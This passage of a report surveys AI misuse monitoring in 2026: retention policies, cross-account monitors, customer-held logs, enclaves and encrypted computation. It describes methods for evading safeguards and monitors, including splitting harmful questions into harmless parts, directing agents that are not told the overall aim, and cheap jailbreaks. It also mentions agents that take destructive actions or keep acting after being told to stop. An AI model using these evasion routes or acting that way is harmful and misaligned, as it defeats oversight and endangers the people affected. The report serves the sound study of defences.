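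This calculation assumes that requests are independent, which makes the method look more accurate than it is, because an honest customer, such as a professional security tester, might send suspicious requests all week. Even if requests were independent, an operator with 100 attackers among a million accounts would flag 79 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers, so it would need to examine the flagged accounts more closely before closing any.

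### From stored requests to a decision

The logs that OpenAI keeps to detect misuse may contain prompts, replies and information derived from them, such as classifier scores. An operator can search such logs for connections between requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of requests that the model has already refused, and for sudden changes of purpose within a session, such as a move from general questions to requests for sensitive data.

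Other connections between sessions don't depend on what the user wants. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) studies an organisation whose AI agents all send their traffic through one gateway. The gateway estimates whether two sessions belong to the same attacker by comparing writing style, timing and the tools the agents used, even if neither session looks unsafe. The paper acknowledges that honest users' sessions may also form groups, since they have working habits too. A large operator could presumably use similar methods to connect someone's work and private accounts.

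People read only a small part of what an operator stores. At Microsoft, reviewers can open a prompt only if the monitoring system has flagged it or it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They look up individual requests from secured workstations after a manager approves access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also there.

Approved Microsoft customers can switch off this storage and human review. Software may still check their prompts and replies as they pass through, and Microsoft may restrict a customer's access if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse. It may also ask the customer to accept human review to avoid further restrictions. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers, so a customer who opts out for privacy runs a higher risk that a mistaken flag will go uncorrected.

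Operators can use flagged conversations to improve their filters, as well as to warn or ban users. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to use flagged conversations to train models for its trust and safety team. An operator that discovers a new technique in its records can block it for everyone, including people whose earlier attempts went undetected.

Developers reported several uses of linked records in 2026. Anthropic's February report on distillation depended on linking thousands of accounts, many of which sent only ordinary questions. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described attempted misuse over the previous few months that ranged from fraud to cyberattacks, including agents that took destructive actions on their own. In some cases the attackers had stolen business customers' credentials. Identity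 checks don't help here, because the thief appears to be a customer who has already passed them. The operator has to notice unusual behavior, which requires some record of how the account usually behaves. Anthropic did not say how many cases it had found.

### Tests of monitors that use past requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models got wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly and refused nearly all the rest. A weak open-weight model then divided each question into harmless-looking parts, asked GPT-5 each part and combined the replies. This produced the right answer 50.6% of the time. Some of those correct answers came from guessing, but the weak model alone did little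 better than chance.

They then tested whether a user's history makes such attacks easier to detect. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a guard model, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but 0.60 on the parts of divided questions. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

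For each user, the researchers then kept the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores and had a model read them together. The latest requests would have worked less well, since they might all be ordinary. With Llama 3 70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for scoring requests separately to 0.86 for scoring users. The smaller Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. A large number of harmless requests in a user's history still caused many false positives. The test also assumed that the operator could trace every request to one person, which is optimistic given the distillation campaigns.

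Brown, Bhargav and colleagues dropped this assumption and built a monitor that works across accounts:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares it with the centres of existing clusters of requests. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
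3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests. If a new request scores high, or if the top scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, the system calls a reviewing model.
4. The reviewing model reads the related requests from different accounts together and decides whether to allow the new one.

Comparing a request with a few cluster centres takes much less time than comparing it with every past request. About 99% of requests had almost no additional delay.

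To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b directed several GPT-5.2 agents, none of which was given the overall aim. gpt-oss-120b solved none of the selected cybersecurity exercises on its own, but solved between 36.7% and 40% of them when it directed the agents. A standard monitor caught this attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. The researchers then mixed the attacks with recordings of harmless sessions.

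| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor also caught attacks earlier. At a looser setting, the slowest 1% of detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor.

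The gain is modest, and the false positives are a problem. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongful refusals. Harmful requests make up a much smaller share of real traffic, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as that share falls. A monitor like this is better suited to choosing which accounts a person should review than to refusing requests by itself.

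Six people who could see the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same prompt under different names. It flagged more of these attempts when related activity built up across sessions, but not when a single conversation grew longer. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that an attacker who works very hard at disguise can still complete part of a task.

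Neither design needs a full archive, since one keeps 30 requests per user and the other keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. But both save only requests that looked suspicious when they arrived. An operator that learns in March about a kind of misuse nobody recognised in February needs the February requests that looked harmless. This is a good reason to store every request for a while, though with a 30-day archive the operator has to learn about the misuse within 30 days of the request.

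### How long operators keep requests

By late 2026, 30 days was the usual period for business customers, but the exceptions differed.

| Operator | Default | Kept longer | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | If the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or other people from harm | OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material |
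| Anthropic, most models | Up to 30 days | Flagged prompts and replies for up to two years; classifier scores for up to seven | Available by agreement |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos | At least 30 days | Flagged content, or if the law requires it | Fable only, temporarily, for eligible customers; classifiers still check every request |
| Amazon and Google, when hosting Fable and Mythos | 30 days, in the host's own cloud | As for Anthropic | As for Anthropic |
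| Microsoft, for models it runs itself | No period in its current terms | Not specified | Approved customers can switch off storage, but automated checks may continue |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the two-year and seven-year limits for its commercial products. Anthropic applies the same limits to flagged chats on its consumer plans.

Microsoft's privacy page once included a 30-day limit on how long the company kept prompts. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a thread on Microsoft's question forum, Simon (2025) noted that the sentence had disappeared and asked whether the limit still applied. A Microsoft employee replied in February 2025 that the company kept prompts for up to 30 days. A forum answer is weak evidence for a customer who has to show an auditor how long the data will exist.

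OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after giving written notice. Under one arrangement, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted form and does not let employees read it unless the law requires it. Under another, called Safety Retention, it may store flagged content and have people review it, but only where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI makes this exception customer by customer, whereas Anthropic made it for everyone who used a given model.

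Some data remains even under zero data retention. For example, OpenAI's promises about customer content do not cover account details or usage statistics. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask separately about logs, metadata and safety signals.

### Anthropic's rule of June 9

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all prompts and replies for at least 30 days on every platform that offered the models. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), this overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements, and customers could not opt out. They could keep their old terms only by staying with older models. Nothing changed for consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

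Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule on the grounds that checking requests one at a time can miss some attacks. Someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and an espionage or extortion campaign may be visible only across many requests. Forrester adds that Anthropic wanted the records to reduce false positives too.

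Anthropic promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for anything other than safety. By default, no employee would be able to read the conversations, and only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones. A log that the reviewers could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

Forrester noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order on voluntarily sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now closely related. The match is weak evidence for this, because 30 days was already the standard limit at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the order concerned access to models before release, not to customers' prompts. Stored records can still reach police or courts by other routes.

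Forrester also warned that any supplier could switch to Fable overnight, before its customers had assessed the model. A hospital might refuse Anthropic's terms and still have its text stored because one of its software suppliers had accepted them.

Microsoft reacted within a day. It was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relayed a Reuters story that cited The Verge. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reported that Microsoft worried staff would share confidential information with the model. The restriction was narrower than some headlines implied. Microsoft removed Fable from the list of models in internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but left other Claude models available, according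 to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Meanwhile, Microsoft was selling access to Fable 5 through its own cloud.

Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had a more lasting difficulty. Willing reports that they could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This overstates the law, since the regulation allows companies to store personal data if they have a lawful basis and suitable safeguards. Anthropic reports that its customers raised more practical problems. A firm that lets another company hold its data must notify its own customers and revise contracts. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers would not be among the people permitted.

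### The change of course in September

On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system to detect misuse across related interactions while keeping its zero-retention promise. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks appear only over time, but said it could detect them without access to customers' sensitive data.

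On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitored records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic said it had designed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Its software would still search the records for misuse, but alerts would go to the customer and no Anthropic employee would have to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that customers now have to find staff to handle the alerts.

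Anthropic's retention requirement still applies to most customers, despite Willing's headline that the company dropped it. In the version that covers Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30 days as the default. Anthropic was still introducing a new permanent system in phases. Until that system is ready, eligible organisations can use Fable with zero data retention, but only for internal business applications, and Anthropic can modify or withdraw this option.

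The temporary option is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's case for the June rule. In the September announcement, Anthropic still argued that it could not detect the most sophisticated misuse by checking each interaction and then discarding the data, and it gave stolen business credentials as an example of what it needed to detect. Yet it allowed a group of large businesses to go without stored records for months. Perhaps Anthropic thinks these customers' own security makes up for the gap, or perhaps it was losing too much business. It didn't report in the announcement how many cases only stored records had revealed, which would have been the best evidence for the rule.

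### The costs to privacy

Storing prompts exposes the people who wrote them to four main risks: theft by outsiders, snooping by insiders, reuse for a new purpose, and self-censorship. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. Ansari observes that the law on monitoring at this stage is less developed than the technology, so for now users depend mostly on operators' promises.

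A breach would expose whatever the operator holds at the time. The operator in the earlier example, which receives 10 million requests a day, would hold 300 million under a 30-day rule. Operators can keep flagged requests much longer. If this operator kept each day's 10,000 or so flagged requests for two years, it would accumulate about 7.4 million, fewer than 70,000 of them harmful. The rest would be innocent questions on sensitive subjects. Anthropic calls exceptions to the 30-day rule rare but gives no number.

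Firms based their 2026 objections on legal duties and contracts, not on a known leak of stored prompts. Anthropic's report of stolen credentials shows that attackers get into business accounts, but not that they reached the monitoring records.

The only public evidence on insider access is the operators' descriptions of their precautions. Approved reviewers, managers' consent and unalterable logs are sensible measures that would make snooping easier to trace, but they don't show how often it happens. Eligible Anthropic customers have some way to check, because they can ask for audit logs that show when someone has opened their data. People on consumer plans have no equivalent in Anthropic's terms for these models.

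Reuse is better documented because companies write it into their terms. Anthropic's earlier privacy policy permitted safety training on flagged conversations even if the user had not agreed to other training. Its commercial terms still allow it to anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics where the contract permits. Both uses go beyond checking whether a particular customer has broken the rules, though users may well approve of them. Such terms can also change, as Anthropic's customers with zero-retention agreements learned in June.

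There is clear evidence that storing requests deters organisations. Microsoft restricted its staff, regulated firms avoided Fable, and the engineer who wrote about Claude's cybersecurity filters chose an open-weight model partly because he did not want to give up his exemption from retention. It is much less clear whether individuals avoid asking about an illness or a legal problem because an operator might keep the question. The June rule provides no test of this, because Anthropic was already storing consumers' conversations before it took effect.

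## Checking requests while limiting who can read them

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a system in which software checks a customer's requests over time but the company's employees cannot read them. Engineers have also designed hardware that hides requests from the operator's own administrators, and mathematical methods that could hide them from the operator entirely. All of these arrangements still require customers to trust someone, and most make some kinds of misuse harder to find.

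### Records in the customer's own cloud

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, prompts and replies stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's own keys, and automated software scans a rolling window of them. Anthropic says the software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the data has reached the customer's storage, and that no employee of either can review it.

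When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team retrieves the case and can then look up the conversations in its own records. Suppose a thief uses a bank's stolen key to ask Claude for help with fifty small steps of an intrusion. The input classifier may pass all fifty, but the monitoring software can analyze them together. The bank knows which of its staff were working when the requests were sent, so it can confirm the theft faster than Anthropic could.

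The design works less well when the customer misuses the model. If the firm is a front for attackers, or the culprit works in its security team, the alert goes to the wrong person. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations, and its ordinary classifiers still check each request. Software that reads one customer's records at a time would miss a project split between two customers, and Anthropic's announcement does not explain whether the system can compare records across customers.

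Anthropic also will not use the stored conversations to train classifiers, so a new attack that the software finds at one bank does not become training data for the filter that protects everyone else.

The system entered public beta in November 2026. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud. Anthropic's September plans also included Microsoft's cloud, but support for it was not yet available. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the host operates the safeguards and the data never leaves the host's environment, so both customers and Anthropic have to trust the host to run the checks properly.

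The Stack pointed out that customers must still keep an archive that monitoring software can read. Thieves could steal this archive, or courts could demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2025 the court in The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never had their data. Under the new arrangement, the data exists in the customer's archive, and neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could get it from the customer.

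### A label instead of the text

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which also reads related requests together but alerts OpenAI as well as the customer.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | The customer's cloud storage | Infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys (still in development in August) |
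| What the customer receives | A Safety Case without prompts or replies | The full alert |
| What the operator's staff receive | No conversation content | The category and severity of the alert |
| Who responds | The customer's security team | The customer investigates; OpenAI may restrict access |
| Latest announced stage | Public beta, November 2026 | Tests with early customers in August 2026; rollout planned from September |

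OpenAI wants to detect people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, accounts that work together, and threats disguised as routine research. It also wants to catch agents that keep acting after their user has told them to stop. In that case the customer has done nothing wrong and would presumably welcome the alert.

The system still has to store something. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, that software cannot detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some earlier information. This system keeps that information in the customer's storage or, in encrypted form, in OpenAI's. "Zero data retention" therefore comes to mean that OpenAI has no copy its staff can read, rather than that nobody has a copy.

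OpenAI's software also has to decrypt the text to check it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between a promise that employees can't see data and a promise that the company's systems can't. Both companies make the first promise. At the time of the article, neither had published the criteria its software uses to classify a request as unsafe, or an independent audit of its design. OpenAI had promised a technical paper for September.

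Disputes over alerts are the hardest part. Suppose OpenAI receives the label "cyberattack, high severity" about a security firm, and the firm replies that it was testing a client's network with permission. An attacker would give the same explanation, and OpenAI can't check it unless the firm hands over the conversations, which may contain the client's secrets. If the alerts were as accurate as the two-stage filter in the earlier worked example, about half the flagged customers would be innocent, and they could clear themselves only by giving up the privacy they had signed up for.

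OpenAI is keeping its existing exception for flagged images because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The new system does not benefit users on consumer plans, which zero data retention never covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

### Enclaves

A customer who does not want to rely on an operator's promises about its staff can ask for hardware that enforces them. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer. The processor isolates it from the rest of the system and encrypts its memory. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, even a malicious cloud company with full control of the server cannot read what the enclave is processing. AMD and Intel sell processors with this feature, and Nvidia has extended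 it to graphics chips, which large models need.

Isolation alone would not help if the operator could put any software it liked in the enclave, so the user's device checks the software through remote attestation. The hardware computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The device checks the signature and compares the hash with the value it expects, since changing even one line of code produces a different hash.

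sol pbc, a small company, uses enclaves for a journal app whose AI model is too demanding for some customers' computers. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) explain that before sending anything, the app checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a signed statement of what the machine loaded when it started, and the graphics chip's evidence, which must trace back to Nvidia. The app also rejects firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, it sends nothing. The expected values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company cannot change them without publishing a new public release.

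If the technician's lab notebook app used an enclave that also filtered for misuse, her question about the bacterial culture would go through these steps:

1. The app asks the server for signed evidence and checks it.
2. The app encrypts the question with a key that only the enclave can use. Any equipment between the two passes on text it can't read.
3. The enclave decrypts the question, and a classifier inside it scores the text.
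4. If the score is low enough, the model writes an answer and a second classifier reads it.
5. The enclave encrypts the answer, sends it back and deletes its working copy. The operator learns how many tokens to bill for and, if the designers have allowed it, whether a classifier raised an alert.

So enclaves are compatible with filtering, but the operator must decide in advance what information may leave the enclave, because it cannot open the prompt later. Monitoring over many requests is harder, since an enclave that deletes everything has no record of earlier requests. It could save scores or past requests in an encrypted form that only the same software can reopen, but this brings back the archive that customers objected to.

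Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that turning on the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed language models by less than 7% on most typical requests.

#### Systems in use

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but not edit, and the device sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. Administrators cannot log in to a running server. Another company relays the requests, so Apple doesn't see the internet address they came from, and an attacker who has broken into one server can't easily direct a chosen person's requests to it.

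Google launched a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, using its own chips. NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired to examine it, found that the timing of traffic through the relay could sometimes reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

Apple and Google presented these systems as privacy features, and their launch announcements describe no classifier that reports misuse to the company. The models may still refuse requests because of their training. Leaving out the reporting was a fairly easy choice because the first uses, such as rewriting an email or summarising a recording, offer little to someone planning an attack.

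According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026 that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference, which runs the company's most powerful models in enclaves. This makes the choice harder for OpenAI, because operators consider monitoring most necessary for these models. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that enclaves can support strong safety checks without routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties.

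Developers also have reason to want enclaves, which can stop the host's staff from copying their models. In a design from Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the model's weights stay encrypted until the enclave has proved what software it is running, and the enclave decrypts them only in protected memory. Anthropic has described a similar design, in which attestation determines which software may use the decryption keys.

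#### Where enclaves fail

Users have to trust the chip manufacturer's design and its signing keys. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device built from less than $1,000 of parts between the processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, and the manufacturers do not claim to protect against that. But the operator, which private inference is supposed to keep out, has physical access to its own servers. Apple hides who sent each request, which helps because an operator that has tampered with one machine still can't choose whose text it gets.

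Attestation also doesn't show what software does. A hash can prove that version 12 of a classifier is running, but users can't learn from it what version 12 blocks, and outsiders can't inspect the classifier's weights if the operator keeps them secret. Each update produces a new hash that devices must be updated to accept. Anthropic revised Fable's filters several times between June and November, so users would have had to keep accepting new versions on trust.

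The LessWrong post goes too far when it claims that nobody could use a subpoena to obtain users' queries. A court can't get text that no longer exists, but it might order an operator to run different software from now on. Public logs like Apple's would let outsiders see that a new version had appeared, though they might not know why.

### What traffic alone reveals

An operator could also look only at metadata: which account sent a request, when and from where, and how long the request and answer were. It already has these details for billing and rate limits. They remain available when the text is in an enclave, unless the designers hide them as Apple does. Under zero data retention, Anthropic can temporarily store limited metadata and hashed prompts for customers who turn on caching, a feature that reduces the processing of repeated text. Hashes could in principle reveal that hundreds of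 accounts had sent an identical prompt, but changing one word would prevent a match.

Metadata is most useful against misuse that requires many requests or many accounts, such as the distillation campaigns. It may also reveal a stolen key if thousands of requests using that key suddenly arrive from a new country at three in the morning.

Metadata can't show what a single request is about. It also produces false alarms, since a laboratory that processes its data overnight looks much like a thief who works at night. An operator could reasonably respond by slowing an account down or asking its owner to confirm a login, but metadata would be poor grounds for accusing anyone of trying to build a weapon.

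Metadata can reveal what an encrypted conversation is about. In the study Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft recorded the size and timing of encrypted data packets as 28 language models streamed their answers. They trained software to pick out conversations about one sensitive topic, money laundering, without decrypting anything. For many of the models, it could find 5–20% of those conversations with no false identifications, even when there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. Several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have since added random padding to disguise packet sizes. The same method could work on traffic leaving an enclave, so an operator that can't read requests inside the enclave may still be able to guess what some people are discussing.

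### Proofs and computation on encrypted data

Cryptographers can replace trust in a chip with trust in mathematics. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could publish a commitment C to its filter, a fingerprint that ties it to particular weights without disclosing them. For each request x it would then prove the following, where f is the filter's scoring function and t is the threshold:

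"I know weights w that match C, and f(w, x) is below t."

The user would learn that the published filter had run and passed the request, but would not learn the weights. The operator could no longer produce valid proofs for C if it secretly replaced the filter.

The proof covers only a calculation, so it doesn't show that the operator deleted the text afterwards or ran no second filter alongside the first. It would be more useful to a regulator who wants to know that a required check took place than to a user who worries about being watched.

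Fully homomorphic encryption is designed to protect the user's privacy. The user encrypts the question, the operator computes on the encrypted data without being able to read it, and the user decrypts the result. Secure multiparty computation has a similar effect, but it splits the data among several servers, none of which can read it unless they collude.

Research prototypes give an idea of the costs:

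| Method | Prototype | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | Up to 15 minutes to prove one run of the model |
| Homomorphic encryption | NEXUS (2024) | BERT, about 110 million weights | 37 seconds and 164 megabytes of traffic per input |
| Multiparty computation | PUMA (2023) | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | About 5 minutes per token |

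At PUMA's speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. Later systems may well be faster, but a chatbot would need one several orders of magnitude faster than PUMA. The zero-knowledge figure is consistent with Ansari's rating of such proofs as a research problem.

Proving only that the filter ran should take less time. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, zkLLM's method would need nearly five minutes for a classifier with 4 billion weights. A probe does so little arithmetic that proving it would take almost no time. But the operator would also have to prove that the activations the probe reads were genuine, which means proving most of the main model's computation.

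Homomorphic encryption also leaves the filter's score encrypted under the user's key, so the operator can't see whether the filter has flagged the request. Faster computers won't solve this. The user would have to decrypt the score and report it, and someone planning an attack would have a strong reason to lie. A designer could require proof that the user reported the score truthfully, or let a third party decrypt the score, but either change gives someone other than the user information about the encrypted text.

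### Alarms and hidden filters

Any filter that can raise an alarm discloses something about the text it reads, but the amount can be small. For example, a filter that sends either nothing or one of eight categories at one of four severities has 33 possible outputs, so each output carries at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits. This is far too little to reproduce a prompt, but a filter built to leak could spell out text over many outputs. A thousand outputs could carry about 630 bytes, or roughly a hundred words.

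An honest filter would disclose much less, because it would nearly always send nothing. The meaning of the categories matters more. Even a single bit would reveal a great deal about someone's private life if it flagged questions about abortion or a banned political party, whereas the label "cyberattack" reveals little.

Operators have a good reason to keep the filter secret, because an attacker with a copy could test prompts against it in private until one got through. But secrecy also prevents users from protecting themselves by inspecting the filter. The operator could add a category to it, on its own or under government pressure, without anyone outside knowing.

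People have argued about the same problem in encrypted messaging for years. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its cloud. The phone would compare a fingerprint of each photo with a list from child-safety organisations. Cryptography would prevent Apple from learning anything about an account until about 30 photos matched. An employee would then look at low-resolution copies and decide whether to report the user.

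Supporters of such scanning argue that encryption otherwise prevents companies from finding material that is illegal to possess, and that matching known images exposes almost nothing about innocent people. Levy and Robinson (2022), two senior technical officials in British intelligence and cybersecurity, wrote that they saw no reason why scanning on the user's device could not be safe in many situations. They suggested that several child-safety groups in different countries agree on the list of images to match, so that no single government could add other material.

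Opponents reply that the limits depend on policy, and policy can change. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in Bugs in Our Pockets (2021) that once the scanner is on everyone's phone, a government need only demand a longer list, and users cannot tell from the fingerprints what the list contains. They also expected people to fool the scanner. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers had extracted an early version of its matching software and made harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of other images. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 and later explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to scan for other kinds.

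The comparison partly favours AI filters. Scanning a message means reading text that a messaging company only has to deliver, whereas an AI operator's computers have to process a request anyway to answer it. A filter on a hosted model also runs on the operator's machines, while Apple's would have run on the customer's own phone.

AI filters are more worrying in another respect, because their developers can extend them to a new subject by editing a written policy and retraining. The filters classify requests by meaning, whereas Apple's list contained particular images, and adding a subject would have meant supplying new fingerprints. Anthropic discloses that its filters block some work on competing AI models, but a user could not have found that category by examining the filter.

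Blocks are easier to monitor than silent alerts. Anyone can send harmless questions on politics or religion and see whether the operator refuses them, but users can't see an alert that goes only to the operator. Both new systems tell the customer about alerts, so a company whose staff discuss a strike could find out if the software flagged the discussion. But the customer is also the staff's employer, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement promises to tell the employee who wrote the prompt.

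## Shared rules among companies

Each company applies the controls described so far only to its own service, so a person refused by one operator can put the same question to another, whose controls may be much easier to get past. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions to find out what a reliable jailbreak would cost someone planning a chemical, biological or cyber attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

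Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs the same tests on models from many developers, shows a smaller gap among newer models. In its chemical weapons test, a single attack succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon, so an attacker able to use either model would choose Neon.

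A single model can also have several sets of rules, because several companies sell it and each may add its own filters.

FAR.AI's remedy is a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. This makes it hard for a company to call the standard impossible to meet, but it also means the standard can't require anything that nobody has built yet.

### Dividing the work between developer and host

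When a cloud host sells another company's model, the two have to settle whose filter runs, who keeps the text and who can close an account. Amazon's Bedrock service turns part of this into a setting that the customer controls. AWS's *Data retention* describes how the setting worked in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out. A customer chooses a mode for its whole account or for one project:

- **none:** Amazon stores nothing and shares nothing.
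- **default:** The model's own policy applies. Amazon may keep text to detect abuse, but the developer does not receive it.
- **provider_data_share:** Amazon may keep the text and share it with the developer.
- **inherit:** The project or account follows the next broader setting.

Bedrock checks the mode set for the project, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first that isn't "inherit". Each model accepts only certain modes, and a request fails if the customer's mode is not one of them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only provider_data_share. Opus 4.8 also accepted that mode, but its text stayed with Amazon whichever mode was used.

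Suppose the software firm sets its account to "none" and gives its lab notebook app a separate project with sharing switched on. The technician's questions can then reach Fable, and Anthropic receives them. The firm's payroll app gets an error if it calls the same model. The firm makes this choice, and the technician may never know about it.

Under the June rules, if a classifier stopped a request to Fable and Opus 4.8 answered instead, Opus's rules covered the answer, so Anthropic didn't receive it. If an attacker got help from the fallback model, as in the tests paddo described, Anthropic would presumably have received the blocked question but not the harmful answer.

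By November the default had changed so that the host kept the records in its own cloud. Eligible customers could also join a public beta that leaves the records in their own storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). To join Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, customers must turn on Google's equivalent of Amazon's sharing mode.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and keeps customers' prompts from OpenAI. But when it began selling Claude in late 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's computers, and Microsoft handled access and billing.

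| What the customer buys | Whose filter runs | Who holds stored text | Who can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude from Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fable through Amazon, June 2026 | Anthropic's, plus Amazon's abuse detection | Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon; Anthropic can withdraw special access |
| Fable through Amazon or Google, November beta | Anthropic's, which the host operates | The customer | The host; Anthropic can withdraw special access |
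| OpenAI's models through Microsoft | Microsoft's | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude through Microsoft, late 2025 | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Microsoft controls the account, Anthropic the model |

If Amazon suspends a customer, that customer can open an account with Google and use the same model that day, unless the companies tell each other about suspensions.

### Hosts as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that governments and developers could ask companies that supply computing power to take on. As securers, these companies protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they log who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and activities. As enforcers, they restrict customers who break the rules.

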